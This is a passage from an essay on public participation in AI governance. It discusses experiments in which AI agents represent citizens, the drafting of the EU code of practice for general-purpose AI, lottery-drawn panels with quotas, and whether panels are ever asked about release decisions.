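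In exercises like these, people choose between answers that someone else has selected. Bachmann and colleagues note that the people who label training data usually don't have to live with the system. The people who do may want to decide which labels to use, whose labels to trust and how much accuracy to give up for safety. People can't raise those questions by ranking four answers.

### Sending an AI to argue for you

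A person can discuss only a few policies a month. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a way round this limit in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews someone about a policy and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI writes the policy and revises it as the agents talk. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies such policies would affect.

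They first ran 1,000 discussions among imaginary people about how to govern swarms of AI agents. The discussions ended at the earliest possible moment because all the participants were already content with the wording. Steingrüber and Baum had worried that a collective process might produce only principles too vague for anyone to reject. This seems to have happened here, so the participants may not have agreed on what to do.

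Anthis and colleagues then made disagreement harder to hide by asking the agents to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. To measure a person's influence, they added up the differences between the budget that person wanted and the group's final budget, halved the total, and subtracted the result from 100. If a person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gave each priority 25, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the score would be 80.

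In nearly 6,000 of these discussions, the imaginary people had more influence if they told their agents to write long messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did agents that ran on Claude. A lottery could therefore give everyone an equal chance of a seat and still lead to a discussion in which people with equally strong opinions have unequal influence.

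The last experiment involved 746 real people. Each spoke for themselves in one discussion with four AI agents and sent an agent to speak for them in another. In a third process, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They considered the first two processes about equally fair. About 80 per cent were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

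These ratings measure how people felt about the process, not whether they changed the policy. Anthis and colleagues say it is hard to identify changes in the group's choice because their budget task is simple. The other four members of each group were also AI agents playing imaginary people, so the experiment could not test what happens when one set of real people replaces another.

Satisfaction can be misleading in any case. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) showed 181 people decisions on subjects such as the minimum wage that all went against their stated preferences. Those who could first explore other people's views and listen to their experiences thought the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. Helping people accept a fair defeat is valuable in a democracy, but as in the 2019 experiment on dividing goods, people can feel heard without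 having power over the decision.

### Who shaped Europe's code of practice

The drafting of a European code is a higher-stakes test, because the result affects what the largest developers do. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The European Commission started work on the code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaign groups and representatives of authors and artists. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the drafts.

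All participants could join the general meetings and send written comments on each draft. The Commission also invited the developers to separate workshops with the experts writing the drafts. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. They complained that other participants had little chance to speak in the general meetings and often could only vote on written questions through an online tool.

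When the Commission announced the process, it justified it by saying that developers would have to follow the code and by promising to share minutes of their workshops with everyone else. Developers' duty to follow the code is a good reason to ask them whether a rule is workable, since campaigners cannot say how long a particular safety test takes. It is a weaker reason to let them discuss in private which dangers the code should cover, because other people would suffer the consequences. Those people can learn from the minutes what happened, but they cannot answer an argument while the drafters are still listening.

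The drafts did change in a way campaigners disliked. Earlier versions listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, made that assessment optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected. The final code, published that July, requires every developer of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Developers must also look for other serious risks, including those to fundamental rights.

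The timing alone cannot prove that the workshops caused the change. The developers had extra meetings from the beginning, so there is no earlier draft written without them for comparison. The drafters may have thought that discrimination was a problem for AI of every size and belonged under other rules. The developers could also have influenced the text without attending any workshop, because the code is voluntary and they could refuse to sign. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Google and others had criticised outside testing, but the final code still requires independent evaluators in many cases.

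Tracing particular sentences would give better evidence. If a developer asked for a change during a workshop, no one else asked for it, and it appeared in the next draft, the extra access would be the likely cause. The minutes might not be detailed enough to show this. The Commission could have made the question easier to answer by giving a randomly chosen set of campaigners the same workshops on half of the chapters.

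### Volunteers, lots and quotas

Nearly everyone who commented on the European code had a professional reason to care about it. An open invitation tends to attract people with strong opinions, spare time or an employer who pays them to take part. A parent with two jobs might be affected just as much by the code and never hear about the invitation.

Organisers of mini-publics try to solve this by drawing lots twice. They might send letters to 10,000 households chosen at random and get 400 volunteers. Suppose 60 per cent of the volunteers have degrees, compared with 35 per cent of the population. A simple lottery for 100 places would probably pick about 60 graduates. To match the population, the organisers can set a quota and draw 35 names from the graduates and 65 from everyone else. They can do the same for age, sex, region and income.

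Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers measure. If half of a country wants AI to slow down, and these people are twice as likely as others to accept an invitation, two thirds of the volunteers will want it to slow down. Quotas on age and income won't correct this if the people who want a slowdown have the same mix of ages and incomes as everyone else. Organisers can also ask volunteers for their opinion when they sign up and set a quota for it, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 for concern about climate change.

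Anthis and colleagues used quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation, but recruited participants from a website where people sign up to answer surveys for money. This method is quick and much better than taking whoever comes first. It still leaves out anyone who would never join such a site, including many people who rarely go online and may know AI mainly as something an employer or government office uses on them.

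A fairly drawn panel can also reach a different answer from the public by chance. If 55 per cent of the public would choose to delay a launch, roughly one in six random panels of 101 people would vote to go ahead, by the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's jury theorem. So a single panel that disagrees with a company may just be an unusual group. Several panels that separately reach the same answer are much stronger evidence of what the public would choose.

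Fulay and colleagues note that in-person citizens' assemblies often have only 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That cost is a serious obstacle for a town council but not for a company that can raise billions from investors. The Collective Intelligence Project reaches people more cheaply through its Global Dialogues. One round asked roughly 1,000 people in 63 countries about AI, including relationships with chatbots. Many disliked the idea of AI replacing close human relationships but made exceptions for care of the dying and for mental health. This round covered far more of the world than an assembly in one city can, but an average of 16 people per country is too few to show much about any one country.

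Members of a panel also change their minds, and panels are partly meant to let them. In the experiment with real people, those who spoke in person moved about 15 per cent of their own preferred budget from some priorities to others. A panel that resembles the public at the start may therefore no longer resemble it by the end. Its supporters can say that it now shows what the public would think after hearing the evidence. That is fair if the evidence was balanced, but if the company under discussion chose all the speakers, the panel may only show how persuasive those speakers were.

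### What the panels never got to decide

Even a perfectly representative panel cannot change a decision it isn't asked about. A company could ask 200 well-chosen people how formal its chatbot should be, follow their advice exactly, and still decide alone when to launch its next model. The public would have changed one of the company's choices, but only a minor one.

Governments can give public input more force than companies usually do, because they can turn it into binding rules, while a company may decline the public's suggestions. Siddarth told Naismith that Taiwan had gathered the views of hundreds of thousands of people on free speech and misinformation, and that platforms there must now show false content less prominently and explain how their algorithms work. She helped with the work and described only its success, so we can't tell from her account whether officials would have passed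 the same rules anyway.

In their exercises, Anthropic and OpenAI asked participants how a chatbot should behave. Anthis and colleagues asked about priorities for safety spending. None of them asked when to release a model or what chance of catastrophe to accept. The European code does deal with acceptable risk, but under its final text each developer defines the levels it will accept and explains why. The White House accord relies on auditors and internal controls, not on a panel of citizens.

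Companies have some good reasons for keeping release decisions to themselves. The evidence may include trade secrets or instructions for a cyberattack, and a panel that takes four months to meet would be too slow in an emergency. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could study confidential material on people's behalf, though their experiments didn't use any. Courts have long handled secret evidence by sometimes letting jurors hear it under a legal duty not to repeat it. Jurors also don't need to be experts on the subject of a case, such as poisons in a poisoning trial.

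Without giving up any power at first, a company could test whether different people would decide differently. Before its next major release, it could draw by lot five panels from its staff and five from the public. Each would hear the same evidence from the same speakers, including critics of the company, and answer the same question, such as whether to release now or spend six more months on safety. Using the same method for everyone would avoid the problem with Anthropic's 2023 exercise, and using several panels would make a chance result less likely.

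If the staff and public panels gave the same answers, replacing one with the other would probably make little difference to that decision. If the public panels chose to wait and the staff panels chose to release, the company would know that the choice depended on whom it asked. It would then have to say publicly which answer it would follow, and an outside body would need to hold the sealed results so that the company could not quietly drop the ones it disliked.
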